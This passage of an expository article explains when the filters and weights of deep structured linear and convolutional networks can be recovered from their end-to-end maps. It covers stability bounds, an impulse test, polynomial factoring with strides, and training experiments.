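‖P(h) − P(g)‖ ≤ E, where E = γ(δ + η)/σ.

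For the second step, let m be the largest absolute value of any entry in the two tensors, and suppose it occurs in P(h). In the exact case, we could recover each layer up to scale by starting at a non-zero entry and varying one layer's index. Malgouyres and Landsberg do this for both tensors, starting from the position where m occurs in P(h). If E is at most m/2, the entry of P(g) at that position has the same sign as the entry of P(h) and at least half its size, so it is far enough from zero to divide by safely.

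The weights that we read off for h and g then differ by at most 5E/m^(1−1/k), where k is the number of layers. The layers of h are balanced, but those of g may be slightly out of balance, because its largest tensor entry may be somewhere else. Balancing them moves each weight by at most another 2E/m^(1−1/k), which makes 7 in total. Adding up the differences over all kS weights gives the final bound,

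distance ≤ 7(kS)^(1/p) · γ(δ + η) / (σ m^(1−1/k)).

In the network with spaced filters, for example, A only rearranges the entries of P(h) into (ac, bc, ad, bd). Suppose the target is (1, 1, 2, 2.1), which no filters can match exactly. The filters (1, 1) and (1, 2) give an error of 0.1, while the filters (1, 1) and (1, 2.05) give 0.071.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Number of layers | 2 |
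| S | Parameters per layer | 2 |
| p | Norm that measures the distance (2 is the ordinary Euclidean one) | 2 |
| γ | Constant in the deep null space property | 1 |
| σ | Smallest non-zero singular value of A | 1 |
| m | Largest absolute entry of P(h) or P(g) | 2.05 |
| δ + η | Sum of the two fitting errors | 0.171 |

The bound is 1.67, about 50 times the actual distance of 0.032. The bound has to hold for every pair of settings, so a large gap for one pair doesn't show that the proof is wasteful. Malgouyres and Landsberg construct pairs for which the second step overestimates the distance by a factor of at most 28, if we measure the difference between the tensors by its largest entry. A better proof could therefore reduce the constant in that step by at most this factor.

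### Small weights in deep networks

The constant C depends on m, the largest tensor entry, so it can differ between settings of the same architecture. With three layers, the bound has m^(2/3) in the denominator. If m is 0.001, m^(2/3) is 0.01, and the bound is 100 times as large as it would be if m were 1.

A largest entry of 0.001 means that the largest weight in each balanced layer is 0.1. If we change one weight by 0.01, the products that contain it change by at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The small weights in the other layers mask the change, and no method of analysis can recover it. The effect grows with depth. In a ten-layer network where the largest weight in every layer is 0.1, the change shrinks by a factor of at least a billion.

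Part of this is a matter of units, since an error of 0.01 is a serious one in a weight of 0.1. Let r be the largest weight of the balanced setting whose tensor contains the entry m, so that r = m^(1/k). If we measure the distance by the largest difference in any weight and divide the bound by r, it becomes

distance/r ≤ 7E/m.

The bound no longer depends explicitly on depth, but it is useful only when the tensor error E is small compared with m. Two balanced settings can't differ by more than 2r in any weight, so the bound adds no information unless E is below 2m/7. It guarantees that every weight is accurate to within r/10 only if E is at most m/70, which is about 0.000014 for the three-layer network with m = 0.001.

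### The converse

An architecture without the deep null space property might still have a stability bound for some other reason. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that this can't happen. Suppose that, whenever the errors are below some limit ρ, the distance between two fits is at most C/m^(1−1/k) times the error. Then the deep null space property holds with the same ρ and with

γ = C √k S^((k−1)/2) σ′,

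where σ′ is the largest singular value of A.

The proof reverses the earlier steps. If two settings have nearly equal maps, the map of one can be treated as noisy data about the other, so by assumption their parameters must be close. Close parameters have close tensors, because changing a few factors slightly changes their products only slightly. The difference T between the two tensors is therefore small whenever AT is small. The length of AT is at most σ′ times the distance from T to the kernel. Combining these two bounds gives the inequality that defines the property.

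The same architectures are stable under both theorems, but not to the same degree. If we start from some γ, calculate C from the first theorem and put it into the second, the new γ is larger by a factor of 7kS^(k/2)σ′/σ. For three layers of four parameters each, this factor is 168σ′/σ.

Malgouyres and Landsberg compare the converse to a proof that a computational problem is NP-hard, because it shows which architectures to give up on, including every non-identifiable one and hence fully connected networks. They say the result was new even for two layers. Earlier work on two-layer problems had usually proved only sufficient conditions, then argued that these required close to the theoretical minimum number of measurements.

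### A better constant for sparse parameters

The bound above uses the smallest non-zero singular value of A on the whole tensor space, most of which may be irrelevant if the parameters are sparse. Each entry of P(h) is a product of one parameter from each layer, so it is non-zero only if all those parameters are non-zero. Suppose three layers have 100 parameters each, with at most two non-zero in each layer. Two such parameter vectors together have non-zero values in at most four positions per layer, so their tensors can differ in at most 4³ = 64 of the million entries.

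*On the stable recovery of deep structured linear networks under sparsity constraints* (Malgouyres, 2020) therefore considers A separately on each block of entries that two permitted supports can produce. The bound then contains σₛ, the smallest non-zero singular value of A on any of these blocks, instead of σ. In the null space property, T is likewise compared only with the kernel of A on its own block. If no non-zero tensor in the kernel fits inside a block, γ is 1. Malgouyres proves a converse for this version too.

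Compressed sensing is the simplest example of this gain. Suppose we measure x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₃ and 0.01x₃. Raising all three parameters by 1 changes only the third measurement, by 0.01, and the smallest singular value σ is about 0.006. But if only one parameter is non-zero, two candidate solutions differ in at most two parameters, so they can't differ by the same amount in all three. For changes to at most two parameters, the smallest singular value is 0.62, which makes the bound about 100 times smaller.

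When the kernel of A contains only zero, σₛ is never smaller than σ. Otherwise σₛ can be smaller, so we have to compare the ratio γ/σ in the general version with γ/σₛ in the sparse version. For the measurements x₁ + x₂ and 0.01x₂ + x₃, the general version has σ ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 141, while the sparse version has σₛ ≈ 0.007 and γ = 1. The ratio is about 141 in both cases, so the sparse version is no better here.

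### What the training inputs contribute

So far A has described the whole map from parameters to outputs on the training data, so a poor constant could come from the architecture or from the inputs. Malgouyres separates the two for convolutional linear networks. The architecture must satisfy a condition on the supports of its filters, and the inputs, which form the columns of a matrix X, must span the whole input space. The bound then has the smallest singular value of X in its denominator.

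The argument applies to any structured linear network. If two networks have end-to-end maps M and M′, their outputs on the training inputs X differ by (M − M′)X. When the inputs span the space, the norm of this difference is at least the smallest singular value of X times the norm of M − M′. A bound on the output error therefore bounds the error in the map, so we can apply the earlier theorem to the architecture alone.

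Suppose a network has two uncorrelated inputs, and the square root of the sum of squares over the training set is 10 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the smallest singular value is 0.1. Two networks whose outputs differ by 0.05 over the training set can then have maps that differ by 0.5 in the weight on x₂, and the error in the factors can grow accordingly. Data in which x₂ varies more would help, but more data of the same kind would not. For example, including every example twice multiplies both the fitting errors and the singular values by √2, so the bound stays the same.

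Malgouyres describes the requirement on the inputs as rather weak, since it basically calls for as many diverse examples as there are input dimensions. It is still stronger than necessary for convolutional networks, because a single input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere spans only one dimension but produces the entire end-to-end filter as output.

### Finding a good fit, and checking the condition

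The theorems assume two parameter settings that fit well, and don't show how to find one. The lifting suggests a method. We could first find any tensor T that makes AT as close as possible to Y, an ordinary least-squares problem, and then find parameters h that make A P(h) as close as possible to AT. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that this gives the same solutions as minimising the error directly.

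With two layers, methods of this kind work for some problems. PhaseLift, for example, recovers a signal from measurements without phase by solving a convex problem for a matrix instead of the signal. With three or more layers, the tensor quickly becomes too large to store, and the second stage is still a non-convex problem without a reliable solution method. Malgouyres and Landsberg (2017) acknowledge in *Stable recovery of deep linear networks under sparsity constraints*, an earlier version of the sparse analysis, that the case for existing training algorithms is mostly empirical. They also see no point in analysing the parameters of a network that fits badly.

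We can easily check whether a fit is good by measuring its error. The deep null space property is much harder to check, because it concerns every pair of permitted settings at once. Malgouyres and Landsberg expect that proving it for a particular architecture will often be difficult or impossible, and an analyst can't calculate the bound without γ and ρ. Proofs are more feasible when A is random, as in much of compressed sensing, but the lifting operator of a real network isn't random. Convolutional linear networks are an exception, because a test on the supports of the filters is enough and takes little computation.

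## Which convolutional networks have filters that can always be recovered?

We can run a convolutional linear network once per input to find out whether every setting of its filters is recoverable. Malgouyres and Landsberg describe such a network as a graph. Signals of length N enter at one or more inputs, called leaves, and one output signal comes out at the root. Each edge has a filter whose support we know, and each node adds up the filtered signals that reach it. The network has no activation functions, and it has no subsampling, so signals keep their full length. Every path from a leaf to the root has the same number of edges, k. We can assume this without loss of generality because we can lengthen a short path with filters that have only one weight.

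### The impulse test

The test has four steps.

1. Set every weight that the supports allow to 1.
2. Send an impulse, a signal with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, into one leaf, and zeros into all the others.
3. Check that every entry of the output is 0 or 1.
4. Repeat for each of the other leaves.

If no entry ever exceeds 1, Malgouyres and Landsberg call the network sufficiently scattered.

The test counts the products of weights that contribute to each output entry. When all the weights are 1, this count equals the entry itself, because each way of choosing a path and one weight from every filter on it adds 1 to the output at the sum of the chosen positions.

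Two filters in sequence, each with three adjacent weights all set to 1, give the output (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). The network fails the test for recoverability because more than one pair of weights can contribute to the same entry. The middle entry is 3 because it sums the products of the first weight with the third, the second with the second, and the third with the first.

Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that if any count is above 1, two different networks have the same function. To build them, we pick two products that contribute to the same output entry. We set the weights in the first product to 1 and all others to 0 to get one network, then do the same with the second product to get the other. In this example, the second output entry is 2, so the two networks have the filters (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in opposite orders.

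If every count is 0 or 1, no two products share a position in the end-to-end filter. In a network with a single path, we can then read all the products from that filter and recover the individual filters up to scale.

The test also detects failures that don't show up in the rank of the lifting operator. In the earlier network of three four-weight filters, where moving one weight from position 48 to 47 made two products collide, the test gives a 2 at position 47.

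### How far apart the weights must be

Two filters in sequence can always be recovered if and only if no distance between the positions of two weights in one filter also occurs in the other. The signal must also be long enough to hold all the products without wrapping around. Filters with adjacent weights share the distance 1, so the filters on a path that contains two of them cannot always be recovered.

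| Supports | Output for an impulse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 2} | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | Fails |
| {0, 1, 2} and {0, 2, 4} | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | Fails |
| {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3, 6} | Nine 1s | Passes |
| {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 4} | Eight 1s | Passes |

Two filters with the same support cannot always be recovered unless each has only one weight. Kohn and colleagues point out that the order of one-dimensional filters with stride one does not affect their product, so such filters can always be swapped.

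The last network in the table passes because every number from 0 to 7 is a sum of 1, 2 and 4 in exactly one way. Suppose its filters have the weights (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 5). The end-to-end filter is then

(1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 10, 15, 30).

Position 0 holds the product of the three filters' first weights. The product at position 1 differs only in the weight from the first filter, so the ratio of these two entries is the ratio of that filter's weights, which is 2. Comparing positions 2 and 4 with position 0 in the same way gives ratios of 3 and 5 for the other two filters.

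Spacing the weights this way requires a long end-to-end filter. A path with five filters of three weights each has 3⁵ = 243 products, so it needs at least 243 output positions, compared with 11 if each filter's weights were adjacent. The spaced network can also produce only a small subset of the end-to-end filters of that length. The three filters above have six weights, two of which only set how scale is divided among the filters, so they can produce a four-dimensional set within the eight-dimensional space of end-to-end filters.

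Strides can also create gaps between weights, although the theorem does not cover networks with strides. After a layer with stride three, neighbouring entries are three positions apart in the original signal. *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) treats these networks as factorisations of polynomials in which some powers are missing.

### The Haar wavelet transform

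The supports {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 4} follow the pattern of the Haar wavelet transform, which describes a signal by averages and differences over longer and longer stretches. The usual version discards every second entry after each level, while the undecimated version keeps all entries and doubles the gap between the filter's two weights from one level to the next.

For example, a network can average neighbouring entries, then results two apart, then results four apart. Each filter has the weights (½, ½), and the end-to-end filter has eight entries of ⅛. If the last filter takes a difference instead, with the weights ½ and −½, the last four entries become −⅛. We can therefore tell from the signs which filter takes the difference.

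Malgouyres and Landsberg give the undecimated Haar transform as an example of a deep network that passes the test. Its graph is a tree, so each leaf has exactly one path to the root. The gap between filter entries doubles from one layer to the next, so the products of entries along that path land at different positions.

### When several paths join

Suppose one leaf feeds two hidden nodes, and both feed the root. If the filters on each path have supports {0, 1} and {0, 2}, the impulse gives (2, 2, 2, 2). We cannot separate the two paths' contributions because the output contains only their sum. If we move the last filter of the second path to {4, 6}, that path's products land at positions 4 to 7. The output is now eight ones, and we can read each path's products separately. In general, different paths from the same leaf must reach different output positions.

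Paths from different leaves can overlap without preventing recovery, because the analyst can send a signal into one leaf at a time. The averages and differences of the Haar transform overlap in this way.

The filters on each path can also be rescaled separately without changing the network's output. In a 2018 talk, Malgouyres and Landsberg show a network with two paths and multiply the filters on one path by 2 and ½ and those on the other by 4 and ¼. They therefore treat two networks as equivalent if they differ only by scale factors that multiply to 1 on every path.

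Even when such a network passes, its lifting operator has a nonzero kernel. This is because the tensor of all products includes products of weights from edges that do not connect, such as the first edge of one path and the last edge of another, and these products do not affect the output. Malgouyres and Landsberg therefore apply their general stability theorem to each path separately and then combine the results.

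### How an error in the fit affects the filters

Suppose two settings of a network that passes the test fit the target with errors δ and η. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that

distance ≤ 7(kS′)^(1/p) · ε^(1−k) · (δ + η)/√N,

where S′ is the number of weights in the largest filter and p is the norm that measures the distance. With several paths, the distance combines the distances on all of them. (The last step of the proof, which adds up the paths' errors, then works only if p is at least 2.)

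The bound has two conditions. In at least one of the two networks, every filter must have a weight with absolute value at least ε. The errors must also satisfy δ + η ≤ √N εᵏ/2.

The first condition is necessary because a filter of zeros makes the output of its path zero. The network's output then contains no information about the other filters on that path, unless they also belong to a path without a filter of zeros.

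Dividing by √N converts the error in the matrix to an error in the end-to-end filter. The N×N matrix of a convolution contains each filter entry N times, so an error of 0.01 in one entry contributes 0.01√N to the matrix error. A longer signal does not make the bound tighter, because it only adds more copies of the same filter to the matrix.

In the three-level Haar example, k is 3 and ε is ½, so ε^(1−k) is 4. If we measure distance by the largest difference between corresponding weights, the factor (kS′)^(1/p) becomes 1, and the bound is 28(δ + η)/√N. When (δ + η)/√N is 0.001, the weights of the two networks agree to within 0.028, or about 6 per cent of their size.

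The factor ε^(1−k) can grow quickly with depth. With five layers and ε = 0.1, it is 10,000, and the bound applies only if (δ + η)/√N is at most 0.000005.

These numbers can be larger than necessary, because ε depends on how we scale the filters, whereas the function and the distance do not. Suppose the largest weights in a path of five filters are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. Then ε = 0.1 and the factor is 10,000. If we rescale the filters so that each has a largest weight of about 0.63, the factor falls to 6.3. An analyst should therefore balance the filters before using the bound. When all five filters have a largest weight of 0.1, rescaling cannot reduce the factor below 10,000.

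### When the analyst has only a list of possible supports

Malgouyres extends the test to sparse networks whose support is unknown but belongs to a known list. Two good fits may use different supports from the list, so their products must not collide with each other either. The test therefore sets all weights in the union of each pair of allowed supports to 1 and applies the resulting network to an impulse.

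Suppose the first filter has support {0, 1}, and the second has either {0, 2} or {0, 3}. Each option passes on its own. Combining them gives the second filter the support {0, 2, 3} and produces the output (1, 1, 1, 2, 1). This fails because a shift by three places can come from the weights at 1 and 2 under the first option, or from those at 0 and 3 under the second. If the options were {0, 2} and {0, 5} instead, the network would pass.

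Limiting the number of non-zero weights is not enough. If two filters each have one non-zero weight, at position 0 or 1, then putting the first filter's weight at 0 and the second's at 1 can give the same function as the reverse. The list of allowed supports must therefore restrict where the weights can be. It must also be fairly short, since a list of 100 supports already requires considering 5,050 pairs, including each support with itself.

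A failed result is less conclusive here than for a known support. Suppose two filters each have a single weight, and the list has only two options, with both weights at position 0 or both at position 1. The combined supports give (1, 2, 1), which fails, but the 2 comes from putting one weight at each position, which isn't on the list. The networks on the list shift the signal by either zero or two places, so we can tell them apart. Failure does prove ambiguity if each layer's support can vary independently of the others, because the list then includes every mixed choice.

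Malgouyres also copies one input signal to all the leaves. The analyst can then no longer probe the leaves separately, so paths from different leaves must not overlap. The undecimated Haar network fails this stricter test because every filter has a weight at position 0, so every path can contribute to that output position.

### What a failed test says about networks in use

Commonly used filters have adjacent weights, and the networks that use them usually have many parallel paths. For instance, two layers of 3×3 image filters with 64 hidden channels between them give a count of 9 × 64 = 576 at the centre of the output. In an early version of their sparse analysis, Malgouyres and Landsberg say that networks will rarely meet the condition. In the published paper, they conclude that the filters used in applications do not meet it, and that this explains why the learned features are unstable.

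Under the theorem, a failed test means only that at least two different weight settings give the same function. It does not show how many settings share a function with another, or whether training tends to find them. The highest count is 2 in both of the following networks, but they differ in which settings can be recovered. In the three-filter network with a collision at position 47, recovery is unique whenever all 12 weights are non-zero. In a network with two parallel paths and one weight per filter, the function depends only on a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, so no setting can be recovered.

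*Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a chain of filters, which has no parallel paths, gives the zero map only if one of its filters is zero, whereas the nodes of a fully connected network can cancel each other out. Up to scale, only finitely many choices of filters in a chain give the same non-zero map. For images, even a chain of ordinary filters that fails the test may have few exceptions, since Achour and colleagues show that factoring a polynomial recovers typical filters up to scale and order.

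However, even a few ambiguous settings can make nearby settings hard to recover. Suppose the network with the collision at position 47 has weights of 1 at positions 3, 12 and 32, one in each filter, and its other nine weights are 0.001. A second network has weights of 1 at positions 0, 0 and 47, and its other weights are 0.001. All the weights are non-zero, so an exact end-to-end filter would identify either network. But both networks almost exactly shift the signal by 47 places, and their end-to-end filters differ by at most 0.001 in any entry. An analyst whose fit is no more accurate than that could not tell which weights are large.

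## Can almost all filters be recovered when a few cannot?

An architecture can fail the impulse test because a few unusual settings are ambiguous or because most settings are. We can distinguish these cases for a chain of filters by treating the filters as polynomials.

### Recovering filters by factoring

A filter with weights (1, −5, 6) corresponds to the polynomial x² − 5x + 6. Applying one filter after another multiplies their polynomials, as Kohn and colleagues show for chains of any length. To recover the individual filters from the end-to-end filter, we therefore have to factor its polynomial into polynomials whose degrees we know.

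Suppose a network has one filter with three weights and one with two, both with stride one, and its end-to-end filter is (1, −6, 11, −6). The polynomial is

x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

One root must go to the two-weight filter and the other two to the three-weight filter, so there are three solutions.

| Two-weight filter | Three-weight filter |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, −5, 6) |
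| (1, −2) | (1, −4, 3) |
| (1, −3) | (1, −3, 2) |

No rescaling turns one row into another. Dividing a fixed set of roots among the filters gives only finitely many solutions up to scale, but the number can be large. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different real roots to ten filters with two weights each.

Complex roots reduce the number of solutions, because a filter with real weights can't contain a complex root without its conjugate. For example, x³ − x² + x − 1 equals (x − 1)(x² + 1), so the only real solution is (1, −1) with (1, 0, 1). Cubics with three distinct real roots and cubics with only one real root each make up a positive share of all cubics. This network is therefore not generically identifiable, although its end-to-end map determines the filters up to scale for a large share of parameter settings.

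### What a stride changes

A stride of two in the first layer doubles the spacing of the second filter's weights, so the second filter's polynomial contains only even powers of x. In general, a layer's polynomial contains only powers of xˢ, where s is the product of all earlier strides. The last layer's stride doesn't affect any of these polynomials, so it can have any value.

For example, let the first filter be (1, 3, 2), with stride two, and the second (1, 5). Their polynomials are x² + 3x + 2 and x² + 5, and the product is

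x⁴ + 3x³ + 7x² + 15x + 10.

Its roots are −1, −2, i√5 and −i√5. The second filter's polynomial must have the form x² + c, up to scale, so its two roots must be opposites. Only i√5 and −i√5 are opposites, so the second filter is (1, 5), and dividing by its polynomial gives the first.

*Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* proves that this works for any number of layers if all strides before the last layer are greater than one. We find every factor that has the special form required by the last layer, assign those factors to it, and repeat with what remains. The method fails to give a unique answer only when an earlier filter also contains a factor of the special form. In the two-layer example, this happens only when the middle weight of the first filter is zero. For example, the filters (1, 0, 2) and (1, 5) give (x² + 2)(x² + 5), and so do (1, 0, 5) and (1,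 2).

### Filters for images

Image filters correspond to polynomials in two variables, which usually do not factor. A 2×2 filter with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the polynomial a + bx + cy + dxy. This polynomial splits into a factor in x and a factor in y only if ad = bc, and randomly chosen weights almost never satisfy that equation.

Larger filters behave in the same way. For example, two 2×2 filters combine into a 3×3 filter, which has nine entries. The two filters have eight weights in total, but multiplying one filter by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by it leaves the combined filter unchanged, so the possible combined filters form a seven-dimensional set. Almost every 3×3 filter lies outside this set.

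If no layer's polynomial factors further, factoring the end-to-end polynomial recovers each layer's polynomial. We then only need to determine which factor belongs to which layer.

Achour and colleagues use the uniqueness of the filters to analyse gradient flow. The exact theorem covers networks with one channel per layer and no biases. Almost every end-to-end filter such a network can produce determines the layers' filters up to scale and, in the second case below, some exchanges of layers.

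| Signals | Condition on the filters | Condition on the strides |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | At least two weights in each | Greater than one in every layer except possibly the last |
| Two or more dimensions | Each extends over more than one position in at least two dimensions | None |

Two layers can exchange filters if the filters have the same size and if the earlier layer and all layers between the two have stride one in every direction in which the filters extend. The filters of three 3×3 layers with stride one can therefore appear in six orders. A 3×3 layer and a 5×5 layer can't exchange filters, and neither can two 3×3 layers if the first has a stride of two in both directions.

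The condition on image filters excludes, for example, networks with layers of size 1×3. Two such layers with stride one would have the same problem as one-dimensional filters, because their polynomials have only one variable.

"Almost every" here refers to volume, and the exceptions may be more common in practice than their volume suggests. Many hand-designed filters, such as Gaussian blurs and Sobel edge detectors, are products of a horizontal and a vertical filter. If two layers both have this form, exchanging their horizontal parts leaves the end-to-end filter unchanged. For example, applying the filter with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) and then the one with rows (1, 3) and (5, 15) has the same effect as applying the filter with rows (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then the one with rows (1, 1) and (5, 5).

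### Every setting or almost every setting

The theorem gives a positive answer for many networks that fail the impulse test.

| Network | Output of the impulse test | Does almost every end-to-end filter determine the layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Three weights with stride one, then two weights | 1, 2, 2, 1 | No |
| Three weights with stride two, then two weights | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | Yes, up to scale |
| Three weights with stride three, then two weights | Six 1s | Yes, up to scale |
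| Two 3×3 image filters with stride one | 9 at the centre | Yes, up to scale and order |

The test and the theorem are consistent because the test requires every setting to be recoverable, while the theorem requires only almost all of them to be. In the stride-two network, the 2 in the middle comes from two products of weights that share a position. One of the two corresponding ambiguous networks has the filters (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0), and the other has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a middle weight of zero in the first filter, so they are among the exceptions the theorem allows.

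For the image filters, a second difference is that Malgouyres and Landsberg count two solutions as different if they assign the same filters to different layers, whereas Achour and colleagues accept that ambiguity.

The two criteria agree when the strides are large enough to rule out exceptions. With a stride of three, a three-weight filter computes each output from a separate stretch of the input. An ambiguity would require the filter's polynomial to have a factor of the form x³ + c, which is impossible because the polynomial has degree two. According to *Function Space and Critical Points*, the zero map is the only singular point of the function space exactly when the combined stride of the layers before each layer is at least the length of their combined filter. Under the same condition, every product of weights has its own position in the end-to-end filter, so the network passes the impulse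 test.

### Close to an exception

Larger strides do not remove the problem that recovery is unreliable near an exception. With filters (a, b, c) and (d, e) and a stride of two, the end-to-end filter is

(ad, bd, ae + cd, be, ce).

If b isn't zero, the ratio of the second entry to the fourth gives d/e, and the rest can then be worked out. But if b is small, both entries are small, and a slight error can greatly change their ratio.

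| First filter | Second filter | End-to-end filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.02, 5, 0.01, 2) |
| (2, 0.01, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 0.01, 5, 0.02, 2) |

The end-to-end filters differ by only 0.01 in two entries, but four of the five weights differ by 1.

Such cases needn't be rare. If b has a standard normal distribution, it is within 0.01 of zero in about 0.8 per cent of networks and within 0.1 in about 8 per cent. As with two adjacent filters, a finite stability constant exists only if the analyst can rule out settings arbitrarily close to an exception.

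### Why training at stride one repeats filters

Training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could end near the exceptions more often than their volume suggests. This often happens at stride one, for reasons that depend on the shape of the function space.

A filter with an even number of weights has a polynomial of odd degree, which has at least one real root. The end-to-end polynomial of a stride-one network therefore has at least as many real roots as the network has even-length filters. Kohn and colleagues prove that the network can produce any end-to-end filter of its total length that meets this condition. It can therefore produce every filter of that length exactly when it has at most one even-length filter.

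If the network cannot represent the best-fitting end-to-end filter, the best filter it can represent lies on the boundary of its function space. Two real roots of a polynomial must merge before they can become complex, as when x² − 0.1 changes to x² and then to x² + 0.1. The polynomial of a filter on the boundary therefore has a repeated root. For two layer filters with two weights each, a repeated root means that the layer filters are equal up to scale.

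Training can also stop at a repeated root when the network can represent the best-fitting filter. If no two of the filters share a root, small changes to the weights can move the end-to-end filter in any direction. For a convex loss, one of these directions lowers the loss unless it is already at its minimum. Every critical point, where the gradient is zero, is therefore either a global minimum or a setting in which two filters share a root. Kohn and colleagues therefore predict that trained networks will often have repeated filters, or filters with repeated parts.

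Training can get stuck at some of these critical points. In one of their examples, the goal is to match the end-to-end filter (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) with a two-weight filter and a three-weight filter. An exact solution exists, but there is also a local minimum at about (1, 0.058) and (1, 0.942, 0.051), which produce (1, 1, 0.106, 0.003). The polynomials of these two filters share the root −0.058.

In a fully connected linear network, critical points that arise only from the division into layers are never traps of this kind, because one can move through weights that give the same function until a downhill direction appears. Here the only nearby weights that give the same function are rescaled versions of the same filters, and these are critical points too. Because the fibre is small, the filters are easier to identify, but training can also get stuck more easily.

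### Experiments with random data

Kohn and colleagues tested their predictions on five networks, all with stride one. For each network they generated 10,000 data sets of ten examples, with inputs and outputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The input was as long as the end-to-end filter, so the output was a single number. They also drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. They discarded runs that had not converged after 15,000 steps, and counted two roots as equal if they differed by at most 0.01 per cent.

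The target in the table below is the end-to-end filter that would fit the data best if the architecture imposed no limits. The last column combines results for different types of target and starting point, so the figures for the two middle networks are approximate.

| Filter lengths | Targets within reach | Runs that matched a target within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 66% | 100% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 25% | 99.7% |
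| 4, 2 | 78% | About 87% |
| 3, 2, 2 | 78% | About 54% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5% | 99.7% |

All the other runs ended with a repeated root. With three two-weight filters, a repeated root means that at least two of the filters are equal up to scale. This happened in about three-quarters of all runs, and in nearly a quarter of all runs all three filters were equal up to scale.

The networks with filter lengths 4, 2 and 3, 2, 2 have the same function space, so they differ only in how they divide the function into layers. The three-layer network has more ways for its filters to share roots, and it got stuck much more often.

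Because the outputs were pure noise, we can infer little about real data from the share of targets out of reach. If a network with the same architecture generated the data with little noise, the targets would be within reach or nearly so. But such data would not prevent the failures of the 3, 2, 2 network, which missed almost half of the targets it could have matched.

If two filters with two weights each are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so the exact end-to-end filter determines both up to scale. But recovery is least stable in this case, as we saw when both filters were (1, 1). Two runs that stop slightly short of the same solution can therefore have noticeably different filters.

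Runs can also end at different functions. In a second experiment, Kohn and colleagues trained each network from 50 random starts on each of 500 random targets. With filter lengths 2, 2, all the runs that converged reached the same solution for 96 per cent of the targets. With lengths 3, 2, 2, they did so for only 22.5 per cent, and reached two solutions for 59 per cent and three or four for the rest. Giving less weight to errors in the middle entries of the end-to-end filter, as some input data would, raised the share with a single solution from 22.5 to 32 per cent.

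Two different solutions can even be equally good. For the target (2, 0, 5, 0, 2), the network with filter lengths 4 and 2 converges to either (2, 0, 5, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 5, 0, 2), which are equally far from the target. Runs that reach different solutions would have different filters even if the filters could be recovered perfectly from the function.

### Training with larger strides

*Function Space and Critical Points* proves that typical data do not lead training to the exceptions if the loss is the squared error, all strides before the last layer are greater than one, and there are at least as many training examples as entries in the end-to-end filter. For almost all such data, every critical point with a non-zero end-to-end filter is regular, meaning that rescaling is the only small change to the weights that leaves the function the same to first order. The function at such a point is also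 not one of the exceptions.

Counting dimensions explains the contrast. With two filters of two weights each and stride one, the end-to-end filters with a repeated root form a surface in three-dimensional space. If the loss is the squared distance to a target, a point on this surface is critical for every target on the line perpendicular to the surface at that point. These lines fill a region of the space, so filters with a repeated root are critical points for a positive share of targets.

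When the first layer has three weights and a stride of two, and the second layer has two weights, the exceptions form a three-dimensional set in a five-dimensional space. For most exceptions, the targets that make the point critical form lines, one for each of the two solutions. Adding the one dimension of a line to the three dimensions of the set gives four, which is too few to fill any region of the five-dimensional space. For the remaining exceptions, where the two solutions coincide, the targets form planes, but these exceptions form only a two-dimensional set, so the total is again four.

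Achour and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions, gradient flow converges for almost all data and starting weights to a critical point with a non-zero end-to-end filter. That filter determines the layers up to scale. Part of the proof uses the fact that gradient flow conserves the differences between the filters' squared lengths. These differences are almost never zero at the start, so two filters cannot both shrink to zero.

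The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the global minimum or that two runs reach the same function. It also sets no minimum distance from an exception, so a typical data set could still lead to a middle weight of 0.01, where recovery is unique but very sensitive to error.

### Biases and several channels

Adding biases to the network makes the biases themselves ambiguous but adds no ambiguity to the filters. In a two-layer network with one channel, a hidden-layer bias β adds β times the sum of the second filter's weights to the output. If the second filter is (1, 2), raising β by 1 and lowering the output bias by 3 leaves the output unchanged. The function therefore determines only the total constant added to the output. The linear part of the map depends only on the filters, so the earlier results still apply to them.

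Several channels are a much bigger problem. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output channel is the sum of filtered versions of all the input channels. Suppose one input channel feeds two hidden channels through the filters a₁ and a₂, and these feed one output channel through b₁ and b₂. In terms of polynomials, the end-to-end filter is

b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = b₁(a₁ + a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)a₂.

We can therefore replace a₁ with a₁ + a₂ and b₂ with b₂ − b₁. If a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1), the original hidden channels contain sums and differences of neighbouring inputs. After the change, each entry in the first channel is twice a single input.

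Fully connected networks have the same freedom, but here the invertible matrix Q mixes hidden channels instead of hidden nodes. Q acts separately at each position of the signal, so larger strides, extra dimensions and wider gaps between the weights do not prevent the mixing.

A network with two layers of 3×3 filters and 64 input, 64 hidden and 64 output channels has 73,728 weights. Its end-to-end map doesn't determine those weights, even though the map has 102,400 filter entries, because the 4,096 entries of Q can vary freely and each choice typically gives different filters. An L2 penalty would limit Q to rotations and reflections, which still leaves 2,016 free dimensions.

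In linear networks like this one, almost every setting belongs to a continuous family of equivalent settings, so the negative result of the impulse test is no longer due to a few exceptions. The theorems for chains of filters still apply if a network processes each channel separately in every layer, because each channel is then its own chain.

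## Do activation functions make parameters easier to identify?

Most networks apply an activation function between layers, which greatly limits such mixing. Malgouyres and Landsberg still justify studying structured linear networks by their close connection to networks that use the ReLU, the most common activation function.

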